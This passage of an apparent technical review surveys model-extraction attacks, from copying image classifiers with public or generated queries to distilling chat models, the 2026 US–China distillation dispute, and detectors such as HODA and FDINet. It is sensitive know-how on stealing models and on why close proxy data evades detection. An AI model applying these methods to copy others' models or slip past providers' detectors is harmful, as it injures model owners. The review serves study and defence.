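Readers often can't tell how much pretraining an attack relied on. In their review of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, Oliynyk and colleagues found only 7 that state whether the victim started from pretrained weights. Eighteen papers state this for the substitute, of which nine trained it from scratch, seven started from pretrained weights and two tried both. Because so many papers omit this information, the reviewers left pretraining out of their scheme for deciding which attacks are comparable. Two attacks can therefore fall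 into the same category even if one started from ImageNet weights and the other from random weights.

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that papers state whether each network was pretrained and on what data. They also suggest checking the copier's pictures for unintended overlap with the victim's training or test data, and removing any that overlap. They leave open how much datasets overlap in practice, partly because preprocessing can disguise shared pictures. They also recommend testing each component of an attack separately, which for pretraining would mean repeating the attack with a randomly initialised substitute.

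### The copier has the same networks

One reply is that this doesn't make the attack any less real. Raj and Varma point out that copiers can use the same pretrained networks as owners, and a thief has no reason to start from random weights just to make the experiment cleaner. If a pretrained network and 60,000 ImageNet queries produce a good bird classifier, the owner has lost something, whether its accuracy comes mainly from the network or from the queries.

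How much of a copy's accuracy comes from the pretrained network matters for estimating what the theft is worth. A rival could train the same public network on a few labelled pictures without querying the victim's model, so the owner's loss depends on how much better the stolen copy is than that network. The difference varies by task. In Correia-Silva and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on task pictures with their original labels came within half a point of the copy trained on unrelated pictures for facial expressions, but fell 12 points behind it for objects.

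The starting network also matters for predicting which other models are at risk. Results from experiments that start from ImageNet weights apply best to victim models whose tasks need the features learned from ImageNet. Oliynyk and colleagues caution that pretrained networks are not equally available or useful for every task, and someone copying a retina classifier may have neither suitable public images nor a starting network that already recognises lesions.

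## Public images as raw material for generated queries

An attacker who can't find suitable public images can train a network, called a *generator*, to produce images instead. The generator can learn from the victim model's answers alone, from a loosely related public dataset, or from a very large collection of web images.

### Generating pictures from nothing

A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and before training its pictures are noise. Truong et al. and Kariyappa et al. both train the generator in competition with the substitute. The substitute learns to match the victim's answers on the generated pictures, while the generator learns to make pictures on which the two models' answers still differ. The pictures don't have to look like real objects. Those from late in Truong et al.'s attack on a CIFAR-10 victim look nothing like the animals and vehicles in that dataset.

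To train the generator to increase the disagreement, the copier needs to know how changing the pixels would change the victim's output. This depends on weights the copier can't see, so the copier estimates it with extra queries. Suppose the disagreement is 0.500 on one picture and 0.502 after a random change of size 0.001. The slope in that direction is 0.002 / 0.001 = 2, so moving the generator's pictures that way should increase the disagreement.

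These estimates use up much of the budget. Kariyappa and colleagues work with batches of 128 pictures. Each training step updates the generator once, testing ten random directions per picture, and the substitute five times:

128 × ((10 + 1) + 5) = 2,048 queries

With ten directions per picture, only 5 of every 16 queries train the substitute. Truong and colleagues found that one direction was enough, which raises the share to 5 of every 7. On CIFAR-10, they needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one direction and 20 million with ten. An estimate from one direction is very crude, but it shows whether to move forwards or backwards. When they randomly reversed half of the estimates, accuracy never rose above 20%.

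With 20 million queries generated from nothing, their substitute reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.5%, and with 30 million it reached 89.9%. The same team had reached 93.5% by sending at most 50,000 different CIFAR-100 pictures. At Google's 2016 price, 20 million queries would cost $10,000 and 50,000 would cost $25. Sending every CIFAR-100 picture again on each of 100 training passes would still take only 5 million queries. Generating queries from nothing is therefore a poor choice for anyone who has a good proxy dataset.

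Generating queries is more useful when the proxy dataset is poor. Kariyappa and colleagues copied a clothing classifier using handwritten digits and reached only 47.26% accuracy. Their generator raised this to 82.9%, using 30 million queries. On traffic signs, however, CIFAR-10 images did slightly better than generated ones, with 89.86% against 88.31%.

The method is also hard to reproduce. Kariyappa and colleagues report that their substitute reached 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 92.26%. They declined to share their code, and when Truong and colleagues rebuilt the attack from the paper, it reached only 45.6%. Results depend heavily on small choices. Truong and colleagues' own result fell from 88.1% to 76.7% when they measured disagreement with the formula that Kariyappa's team had used, probably because its slopes shrink towards zero as the substitute approaches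 the victim. A copier would have to find good settings by trial and error, and Truong and colleagues' query counts leave out the queries needed for that search.

### Teaching the generator with a public dataset

A little real data greatly reduces the number of queries an attack needs when it generates its own pictures. When Kariyappa and colleagues gave their generator 100 of the victim's training pictures, the attack needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries and reached at least 0.97 times the victim's accuracy. Few copiers have such pictures, but a generator can also learn from public ones what photographs look like. The usual method is a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, in which a second network is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones and the generator is trained to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real.

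*Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) trains a GAN on a public dataset whose classes differ from the victim's, then searches for generated pictures that the victim assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. The search starts with 30 random inputs to the generator, keeps the ten whose pictures come closest to this goal, makes slightly altered copies of these inputs, and repeats for up to ten rounds. One training picture can therefore take more than 200 queries, and the paper sets no limit on the total.

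The generated pictures can look strange. In one search for the bald uakari, a monkey with a red face, a generated dog's snout turned into a red stain, and the victim classified the picture as a bald uakari with 99.98% confidence. The next table shows copies of a CIFAR-10 victim whose own accuracy is 82.5%. In the middle column, the copier sends the public pictures to the victim directly, as in Knockoff Nets.

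| CIFAR-100 classes available | Public pictures sent directly | Generated pictures, after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| 40 | 65.7% | 76.5% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 69.9% |

The generator helps most when the public dataset is small. This is partly because a generator can produce unlimited pictures, while six CIFAR-100 classes contain only 3,000 training pictures. An experiment with a classifier of ten monkey species better separates the effect of quantity from that of the search. The victim's accuracy was 77.4%. The copy's accuracy was 54.7% when celebrity portraits were sent directly, 57.3% with pictures from a generator trained on such portraits, and 69.4% when the search was added, so most of the gain came from the search.

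The search also made resemblance less important. The generator trained on cats and dogs beat the one trained on faces by 7.7 points without the search, but by only 2.2 points with it. But the two generators had different designs, and each score comes from a single run.

Both this search and generation from nothing rely on soft labels. With hard labels, a tiny change to a picture usually leaves the label the same, so the copier learns nothing about the slope. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* solves this by training the generator on the substitute's slopes, which the copier can compute without queries. The generator's pictures should look like the public ones, and the substitute's predictions for them should be spread evenly over the classes. The copier trains the generator and substitute in turns, and only the substitute's training uses queries.

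The victim was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy. The budget was 8 million queries with hard labels and 20 million with soft labels.

| What taught the generator | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, such as furniture and trees | 92.06% | 93.96% |
| 10 of those classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
| House numbers | 84.83% | – |
| Computer-drawn circles, triangles and other shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |

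House numbers, drawn shapes and ten classes of real objects worked about equally well with hard labels, so the content of the images seems to matter little when they have little variety. Using forty classes instead of ten added more than six points. Truong and colleagues had reached only 66.6% by sending house numbers directly to a similar victim, even with soft labels. A generator can apparently get much better results from a poor proxy, but here it used 160 times as many queries.

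Resemblance between the proxy images and the private training data mattered far more when the victim had 100 classes. Sanyal and colleagues copied a CIFAR-100 classifier with 78.52% accuracy. Their copy reached 72.83% when they trained the generator on CIFAR-10, but only 43.56% when they used drawn shapes. The style of drawing also had a large effect. Against a CIFAR-10 victim, large shapes alone gave 80.34% and small shapes alone gave 56.30%. They fairly describe the attack with drawn shapes as needing no data, but the attacker still has to guess which drawings will work.

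### Generators trained on the web

A copier no longer has to train a generator, because *diffusion models* such as Stable Diffusion, which start from noise and remove it step by step, are already trained on huge collections of captioned pictures. These models generate images from text prompts, so the copier needs to know the names of the victim's classes.

In *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, Hondru and Ionescu (2023) used generated pictures to reduce the number of queries. For each CIFAR-10 class, they generated 5,000 pictures from prompts such as "A photo of a dog". They sent the victim some that looked typical of their class, and labelled each of the others based on its five most similar labelled pictures. The substitute, which had been pretrained on TinyImageNet, agreed with the victim on 54.08% of test pictures with 640 queries and 75.37%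 with about 41,000.

They also trained a substitute without querying the victim, using the class name in each prompt as the label. It reached only 52.68% accuracy, which they take as proof that stealing a model requires querying it, but the baseline looks too weak to prove that. With 16 or fewer images per class, it scored about 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the training or the labels.

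Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, used the same idea and got a very different result. They first trained the substitute on Stable Diffusion images, using the prompts as labels, and then continued training with the victim's hard labels.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | No queries | With queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 93% | 80.6% | 87.86% (200,000 queries) |
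| CIFAR-100 | 79.9% | 45.5% | 60.51% (150,000 queries) |

Most of the substitute's accuracy came from the generator. On CIFAR-10, it reached 81.51% with 5,000 queries, barely more than with no queries. The paper mainly claims an average improvement of 27.37% over earlier attacks with a hundredth of their queries. That figure is a poor measure of how much the attack copies from the victim, because a substitute that has never received the victim's answers isn't a copy of it. Queries added 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100, but only at budgets well above the 60,000 that Orekondy and colleagues used.

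*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) searches Stable Diffusion's latent space for images that leave the victim uncertain, without relying on class names, and sends the victim a cluster of similar images around each one. The victim models started from ImageNet weights. The table shows agreement when the victims returned hard labels, with ImageNet images for comparison.

| Victim | 2,000 queries: ImageNet | 2,000 queries: DiMEx | 100,000 queries: ImageNet | 100,000 queries: DiMEx |
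|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 45.2% | 52.1% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Traffic signs | 42.1% | 55.4% | 96.8% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.4% | 41.5% | 79.2% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% | 59.4% |

DiMEx has a clear lead over ImageNet with 2,000 queries, but none of the copies made with so few queries would be usable. With 100,000 queries, the lead is at most about four points, and ImageNet does slightly better on traffic signs.

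Some of the paper's details also call for caution. The search maximises the entropy of the victim's probabilities, but a single hard label always has zero entropy, and the paper doesn't explain what the search uses instead. It also reports 85.2% agreement on CIFAR-10 after 100,000 queries for Truong and colleagues' method, whereas Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy.

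Knowing the class names seems to help more than this kind of search. Hondru and Ionescu reached higher agreement on CIFAR-10 with 640 queries than DiMEx did with 2,000, although the victim and substitute models differed.

### Comparing the costs

The table compares the approaches on CIFAR-10 victim models with accuracies between 93% and 96%. The first row, in which the copier sends public images directly, is for reference.

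| Approach | Data needed | Queries | Accuracy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pictures sent directly (Truong and colleagues) | A closely related dataset, CIFAR-100 | 50,000 different pictures | 93.5% | No varied or related dataset exists |
| Generation from nothing (Truong and colleagues) | None | 20 million | 88.1% | The service charges or limits queries, or returns only hard labels |
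| Generator taught by public pictures (Sanyal and colleagues) | A loosely related dataset, or drawn shapes | 8 million | 84.5% to 92.1% | The victim has many classes and the public pictures are too simple |
| Ready-made diffusion model (Shi and colleagues) | The names of the classes | 200,000 | 87.9% | The generator draws the classes badly, or the copier can't name them |

The second row assumes soft labels, and the last two assume hard labels. No approach beats a closely related public dataset on accuracy or number of queries. Even a dataset that is an imperfect match can compete with a diffusion model. Hondru and Ionescu found that CIFAR-100 images produced better copies of their CIFAR-10 victim models than Stable Diffusion images did when the attacker could make between 32 and 1,024 queries per class.

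### The generator's training data becomes the proxy

Thesia and Suthar's attack generates its queries with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. Those images serve as a proxy dataset, although Thesia and Suthar call the attack data-free because the copier has no images related to the victim's task. How closely the training images resemble the private data still matters, but it is harder to check because the copier sees only the generator's output.

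Hondru and Ionescu used a standard score, the Fréchet Inception Distance, to measure how far their generated images were from the real ones. The distance was 31 for food, 36 to 47 for CIFAR-10 and 174 for facial expressions. They used a different generator for the faces, so the subject matter may not explain the whole difference.

The web pictures might include some of the owner's training pictures, if the owner collected those online. That would be an indirect version of the closed world, but without its guarantee, because the copier sends new pictures rather than the originals.

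Generated queries also depend on class names that describe what to draw, such as "kitchen" or "garage". A factory's classifier might sort photographs of metal parts into classes with names like "fault type 1", which don't describe what the parts look like. Generated queries may therefore work best where a copier has least need to steal a model, because a generator that draws the classes well can produce labelled training images without the victim model.

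These studies don't show how well generators would work on specialised tasks. Thesia and Suthar cite medical imaging as a field with no public proxy, but they tested their attack on digits, traffic signs and everyday objects. None of the other generator studies here used a medical victim model either, so it is unknown whether a generator could help with the retina scans on which ImageNet did worst.

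## Public text as a stand-in for language models

A public substitute should be easier to find for private text than for retina scans. Film reviews, encyclopedias and parliamentary debates cover different subjects but share most of their words and grammar, so unrelated text usually has more in common with a private text dataset than unrelated photographs have with a private image dataset. The classic experiments were done in 2019 and 2020, before chat models, when a typical language model did one task, such as classifying reviews or translating.

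### Wikipedia passages and random words

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied four models built on BERT, a network that Google had pretrained on ordinary text. One classified sentences as positive or negative. Another judged whether one sentence followed from a second, contradicted it or did neither. The other two answered questions about a paragraph, one by picking out a phrase from it and the other by saying yes or no. The copies also started from BERT.

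The copier sent either Wikipedia text or strings of words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary. Three of the tasks need two related texts, so Krishna and colleagues made the second from the first. For sentence pairs, they replaced three words in the first sentence. For questions, they took random words from the paragraph, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark, so even the Wikipedia paragraphs came with nonsensical questions.

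| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Sentence pairs | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Picking out a phrase (F1) | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes or no | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed to train | 66.8% |
| Yes or no, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% |

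F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

On the first two tasks, random words worked almost as well as real text. Copies of CIFAR-10 classifiers had learned nothing from random pixels, but random words are much closer to real data. "Dreadful" suggests a negative review wherever it appears, and BERT already has a representation of the word. A closer visual equivalent might be Asano and Saeed's shuffled patches of a real photograph, which also worked well.

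Real text mattered more when queries were scarce. With a tenth of the queries, the copied sentiment model scored 89.6% using Wikipedia sentences and 75.9% using random words. For picking out phrases, a copy trained on random words needed ten times as many queries to score about the same as one trained on Wikipedia text (85.8 versus 86.1).

The yes-or-no model was the hardest to copy. Krishna and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no answers may carry too little information for such a complex task, or that the victim's answers were too inaccurate to train a good copy. The Wikipedia copy scored 66.8%, only 4.7 points above the 62.1% from always giving the more common answer. That was about a third of the victim's improvement over the same baseline. With 50 times the queries, the copy achieved about three quarters of it.

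Random-word queries did even worse when the victim model could label questions unanswerable. Krishna and colleagues trained another phrase-picking model with this option, and it labeled 97.2% of the random-word queries and 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries unanswerable. On answerable questions, the copy trained on random words scored 26.6 and the copy trained on Wikipedia scored 67.6, compared with 82.1 for the victim. Object detectors pose a similar problem when they return an empty list for an unrelated picture.

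Returning only the top class gave little protection. Copies trained on Wikipedia text scored at most 0.8 points lower, which fits the evidence from image models that soft labels matter less when there are few classes.

### How much of this came from BERT

Krishna and colleagues trained a substitute without a pretrained language network, a test that many image studies leave out. They used QANet, a small question-answering network. It scored 79.5 when trained on the victim's answers to the original questions, so it could learn the task. It scored 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with random words. Using Wikipedia therefore lowered its score by about 21 points, compared with 4.5 for the substitute that started from BERT. Public text worked well mainly because that substitute had already been pretrained on language.

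The victim's answers to nonsense were also partly arbitrary. Five victims that differed only in their random seeds agreed closely on real test questions, with an average F1 of 90.4 between their answers. This fell to 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Queries on which the five agreed produced better copies than the same number chosen at random, probably because those answers reflected the task more than the quirks of one training run.

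### Translation systems

A translation system returns whole sentences, so it is closer to a modern chat model. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained a victim model to translate German TED talks into English, then copied it using Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

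The victim's translations of TED talks scored 34.6 BLEU. A copy made with the victim's own source sentences scored 34.4, and a copy made with three times as much data from Europarl scored 33.9. The Europarl copy's translations also closely matched the victim's, scoring 67.7 BLEU against them, while two systems trained on identical data from different random seeds scored only 62.1 against each other.

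Wallace and colleagues copied commercial English-to-German services from Google, Bing and Systran, using about 4.5 million public sentences. The copies came within 0.6 BLEU of the originals on news and within 0.9 on TED talks. The team estimated that the data could cost as little as $10.

In their Nepali-to-English test, Google's service scored 22.1, the copy 22.0 and the best public system 15.1. The copier's sentences came from Nepali Wikipedia and web pages, which anyone could download, so the victim's translations probably account for most of the copy's seven-point lead over the public system.

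### Standing in for prompts

Today's chat models learn mostly from the public web, so almost any public corpus overlaps their training data, and public text no longer has to replace a hidden dataset of the same kind. This overlap doesn't help a copier much, because the copier wants a model that answers requests well. If the copier's model agreed with the chat model on how to continue web pages, the inclusion guarantee would limit their disagreement only on web pages.

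The copier lacks a good set of *prompts*, the requests that people type into a chat model. Public collections of instructions, mathematics problems and programming exercises can stand in for users' requests, or for the questions the developer used late in training, which are often private. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) note in *OpenThoughts* that the best reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, often rely on proprietary datasets about which little is known.

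The answers have changed too. The copier typically receives a long text and trains the substitute to predict each word, or piece of a word, from the prompt and the words before it. With yₜ for the victim's word at position t and x for the prompt, the loss is

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the substitute assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 to the first three words of the victim's answer, those words add −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.25), or about 2.30, to the loss. Each word acts as a hard label chosen from a vocabulary of many thousands. A 1,000-word answer therefore supplies 1,000 labels, and an attacker may need far fewer queries than if each answer supplied only one. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes three well-known distillation sets, S1, S1.1 and LIMO, that contain only 817 to 1,000 questions each.

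### Which questions work

Guha and colleagues measured how the choice of prompts affects ordinary distillation, using the openly released DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. They compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. They took 31,600 questions from each source, repeating some if there were too few. They then collected the teacher's answers and trained a fresh copy of the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for each source. The table gives the student's average score on tests in the same subject as the questions.

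| Questions | Best source | Lowest-ranked source |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| Mathematics | 58.8 | 38.6 |
| Science | 45.3 | 21.1 |

Averaged over tests in all three subjects, students trained on the best source of programming questions scored 38.8, and those trained on the worst scored 21.6. The paper also reports scores, apparently for the untrained student, that average about 31 on the same tests, so a bad set of questions may have made the student worse. The choice of questions mattered about as much as the choice of teacher, since in a later comparison three teachers answering programming questions produced students with averages between 29.0 and 44.2.

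No type of source was consistently best. Questions people posted on forums did well, but so did some written by a language model.

Using a wider variety of sources helped less than the image experiments would suggest. Students trained on questions from the two best programming sources averaged 41.3, and those trained on the best sixteen averaged 36.4. Guha and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than diversity. The comparison doesn't fully separate quality from diversity, because each added source ranked lower than the ones before it.

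Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, avoided that problem by drawing every question from one collection of mathematics problems. They requested 64,000 answers each time, varying the split from 128 answers for each of 500 problems to 4 answers for each of 16,000, and kept only the correct ones. For each of the four student models, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was virtually the same across these splits.

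Yu and colleagues also trained students only on answers that reached the wrong result. These students achieved 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on correct answers. The researchers infer that a student mainly learns a way of working through problems and applies it to knowledge it already has. This resembles the BERT case, where much of the copy's performance came from the copier's pretrained network.

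The two studies are compatible, because the source of the questions can matter a great deal even if the number of different questions from a good source hardly does. Both concern reasoning, however, and Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, point out that reproducing a model's general ability takes prompts from many more domains and usually a much larger budget. Both studies also measure the student's usefulness by its test scores, which don't show how closely it copied the teacher.

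### The dispute over Chinese developers

In 2026, distillation became a source of friction between the United States and China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Some details are hard to reconcile. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

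China rejected the advisory the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited the country's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

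The accused companies had not responded to the American firms' claims by 20 July, according to the Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some outside researchers defended Moonshot that month, citing technical innovations in its Kimi K3 model and a lack of evidence.

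Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

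Little is public about the prompts. Reuters found published Chinese research that openly used American models, including a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples. Anthropic says the prompts in the disputed campaigns focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, and that some were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Its one approximate example is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support insights with complete reasoning, and Anthropic says it received variations of this prompt tens of thousands of times. One approximate prompt isn't enough to tell whether the companies used public question sets, wrote their own or generated them with another model.

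## Detecting queries that do not match the private data

A model's owner knows what the private training data looks like, and someone trying to copy the model usually doesn't. The owner can therefore check incoming queries against that data and refuse or investigate those that don't match, such as photographs of herons and sofas sent to a classifier of kitchens, bars, offices and garages. It is hard to do this without turning away honest customers, who also send unusual pictures.

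### A filter in front of the model

Atli and colleagues built the most direct detector, a second classifier that checks each picture before it reaches the victim model. They trained it to separate the victim's own training pictures from 90,000 ImageNet pictures, 90 from each class. They started with a 101-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer, which takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

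The experiment used the victim's test pictures to imitate queries from honest users. It imitated copiers with 10,000 other ImageNet pictures, and then with 20,000 from OpenImages, which the filter had not seen in training.

| Victim | ImageNet queries caught | Honest queries flagged | OpenImages queries caught | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
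| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% | 96% | 4% |
| Birds | 93% | 7% | 93% | 7% |
| Objects (Caltech256) | 63% | 44% | 61% | 41% |

The filter works well for specialised tasks and badly for general ones. Caltech256 consists of images of everyday objects, as does much of ImageNet. Atli and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that rejects over 40% of honest queries is unusable.

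The OpenImages results show that the filter can recognise images from a collection it wasn't trained on. But OpenImages is another broad collection of everyday photographs, so the test doesn't show how the filter would handle a narrower proxy such as CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign figures may also overstate the filter's accuracy. Atli and colleagues enlarged those pictures from an original width of 32 pixels, so the filter may partly have learned to tell blurred pictures from sharp ones. If so, it might reject an honest customer's sharp photograph of a dog.

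Atli and colleagues also tried three existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs. One measures how far a picture's internal features are from those of the nearest class. When it flagged 5% of honest queries, it caught 99% of the ImageNet queries sent to the retina victim and 91% of those sent to the CIFAR-10 victim, but only 12% of those sent to the bird victim. Training on ImageNet pictures therefore seems to matter most when the proxy dataset includes pictures of the victim's subject.

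### How hard the queries are for the victim

An owner can't normally know which dataset a copier will use. Atli and colleagues trained their filter on the same kind of pictures as the copier sends, which Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) call unrealistic in *HODA*. The OpenImages test only partly addresses this objection. HODA, the method Sadeghzadeh and colleagues propose, needs no examples of attack queries.

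The owner saves copies of the victim model at intervals during its training and runs every query through all of them. A picture is easy if the early copies already give the final copy's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and hard if the answer keeps changing until late. Suppose five saved copies answer "car", "ship", "truck", "truck" and "truck". The answer stops changing at the third copy, so the picture's hardness is 2, counting from 0.

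Many pictures that resemble the private data are easy for the victim model to classify, but few proxy pictures are. HODA builds a histogram of each user's hardness scores and measures its distance from the normal histogram as one minus the correlation between the two. The alarm threshold is the largest distance among 40,000 simulated honest users, which keeps false alarms rare as long as real users resemble the simulated ones.

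With 11 saved copies of the victim model and 100 queries per user, HODA caught every simulated attacker who sent CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet images to a CIFAR-10 model, or ImageNet images to models that classify birds and objects. It flagged at most 0.02% of honest users. HODA makes 11 predictions per query instead of one.

The result for the object victim is surprising, since Atli and colleagues' filter did so badly there. HODA probably does better partly because it judges 100 pictures together, which greatly improves even a weak filter. If a filter flags 63% of a copier's pictures and 44% of an honest user's, it flags about 315 of the copier's pictures and 220 of the honest user's out of 500 each. Chance moves each count by only about 11 either way, so a threshold halfway between them would almost always tell the two users apart.

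That calculation treats an honest user's pictures as independent draws from the private distribution, but real customers' pictures aren't independent. A shop that sells ladders will send pictures of ladders every time. HODA's low false-alarm rate depends on a similar assumption, because its simulated honest users send the victim's own test pictures. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also simulated honest users who sent STL-10 photographs of CIFAR-10's classes, and HODA flagged 5.27% of these users, more than 250 times the usual rate. A higher threshold removed nearly all of these false alarms with almost no loss of detection, but to choose that threshold, an owner would have to know what honest users send. The method also assumes that the owner can tell which queries come from the same user.

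### How far the queries lie from the training data

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the victim's internal features instead. For each class, the owner chooses 20 to 100 training pictures, called anchors, that the victim classifies with high confidence. When a query arrives, the victim assigns it a class, and the detector measures how far the query's features are from those of each anchor in that class, at five layers of the network. With 100 anchors, this gives 500 distances. A small network, trained on private pictures and on examples from other datasets, uses the distances to judge whether the query looks foreign. The detector raises an alarm if too many queries in a batch look foreign.

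Their copiers used proxy datasets on the same subject as the victim's data, which is a harder test of detection than ImageNet. The table shows results for copiers who followed the Knockoff Nets procedure, with false alarms in brackets.

| Victim | Proxy dataset | Caught from 50 queries | Caught from 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | TSRD, other traffic signs | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
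| Skin cancer | BCN20000, other skin pictures | 88.7% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Faces | LFW, other faces | 83.9% (0.3%) | 93% (0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 80.3% (4.1%) | 90% (0%) |

Generated queries were easier to detect. FDINet detected at least 99.8% of the batches from Truong and colleagues' generator, even when each batch contained only 50 queries.

HODA's objection applies here too. For three of the four victims, the foreign examples that trained the detector came from the same collection as the copier's pictures, although the pictures were different. The zeros in the last column are also compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 3%, because each test seems to have used only about 100 batches. All the rates for 500 queries are whole percentages, which suggests that number.

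### A closer proxy makes a better copy and a weaker signal

Yao and colleagues attribute the low detection rate for CIFAR-10 to the overlap between CINIC-10 and the private data. The overlap also helps the copier, whose CIFAR-10 copy had the correct class among its top three answers 97.2% of the time. The figure was 34.3% for the copy of the traffic-sign model, and FDINet detected that attack every time.

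Atli and colleagues concede that their filter can do no better than guessing if an attacker has plenty of images from the same distribution as the private data. They argue that this is true of any method that looks for out-of-distribution inputs.

The total variation distance, which limited how much worse a copy can do on private data than on proxy data, also limits detection, because it applies to any set of pictures, including the set that a filter flags. If honest users send pictures from the private distribution, then for a single query

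detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

At the distance of 0.20 in the earlier example, a filter that flags 1% of honest queries could catch at most 21% of the copier's. Larger batches can help, because the distance between batches of *n* independent queries can be up to *n* times as large. If the distance between single queries is zero, the filter can't tell the copier's queries from honest ones, however many it judges together.

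A small distance therefore favours a good copy and makes its queries harder to detect. Detection becomes possible when the distance is large, but the copy can still be good. For traffic signs, Atli and colleagues' filter caught 99% of ImageNet queries and flagged 1% of honest ones, so the distance must be about 0.98 or more. At that distance the bound on the copy's errors is almost useless, yet the copy had a relative accuracy of 0.97.

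The trade-off is therefore a tendency, with exceptions that matter to model owners. A filter adds little protection for a retina classifier, since copies made with ImageNet are poor anyway, and it can't protect a classifier of everyday objects. It is most useful for a model like the traffic-sign classifier, where unrelated pictures are easy to recognise but still produce a good copy.

### When most users are honest

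Whether a 1% false-alarm rate is low enough depends on how many users are copying the model. Suppose a service has 10,000 customers, ten of whom are copying the model, and a detector catches 99% of copiers. The table shows the results at three false-alarm rates, the first and last of which come from the HODA experiments.

| False-alarm rate | Honest customers flagged | Share of flagged customers who are copying |
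|---|---|---|
| 5.27% | 526 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.02% | 2 | 83% |

At a 1% false positive rate, ten of every eleven flagged customers are innocent, so the owner can't simply close every flagged account. If the detector tests every customer weekly and its errors are independent from week to week, it will flag about 41% of honest customers at least once in a year.

A filter that judges pictures one at a time would refuse about ten of every 1,000 pictures an honest customer sends to the traffic-sign classifier. That might be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs but not for a safety system that needs an answer every time.

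### Comparing batches of text with normal use

A general chat model has no narrow subject against which to check a query, so a provider has to compare incoming messages with ordinary use instead. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare batches of 1,500 messages with past traffic. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

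MMD² = similarity within the batch + similarity within normal traffic − 2 × similarity between the two

Averages of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.25, for example, give a result of 0.30. If the batch comes from the same source as normal traffic, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. The detector sets its threshold by comparing batches of normal traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of copying.

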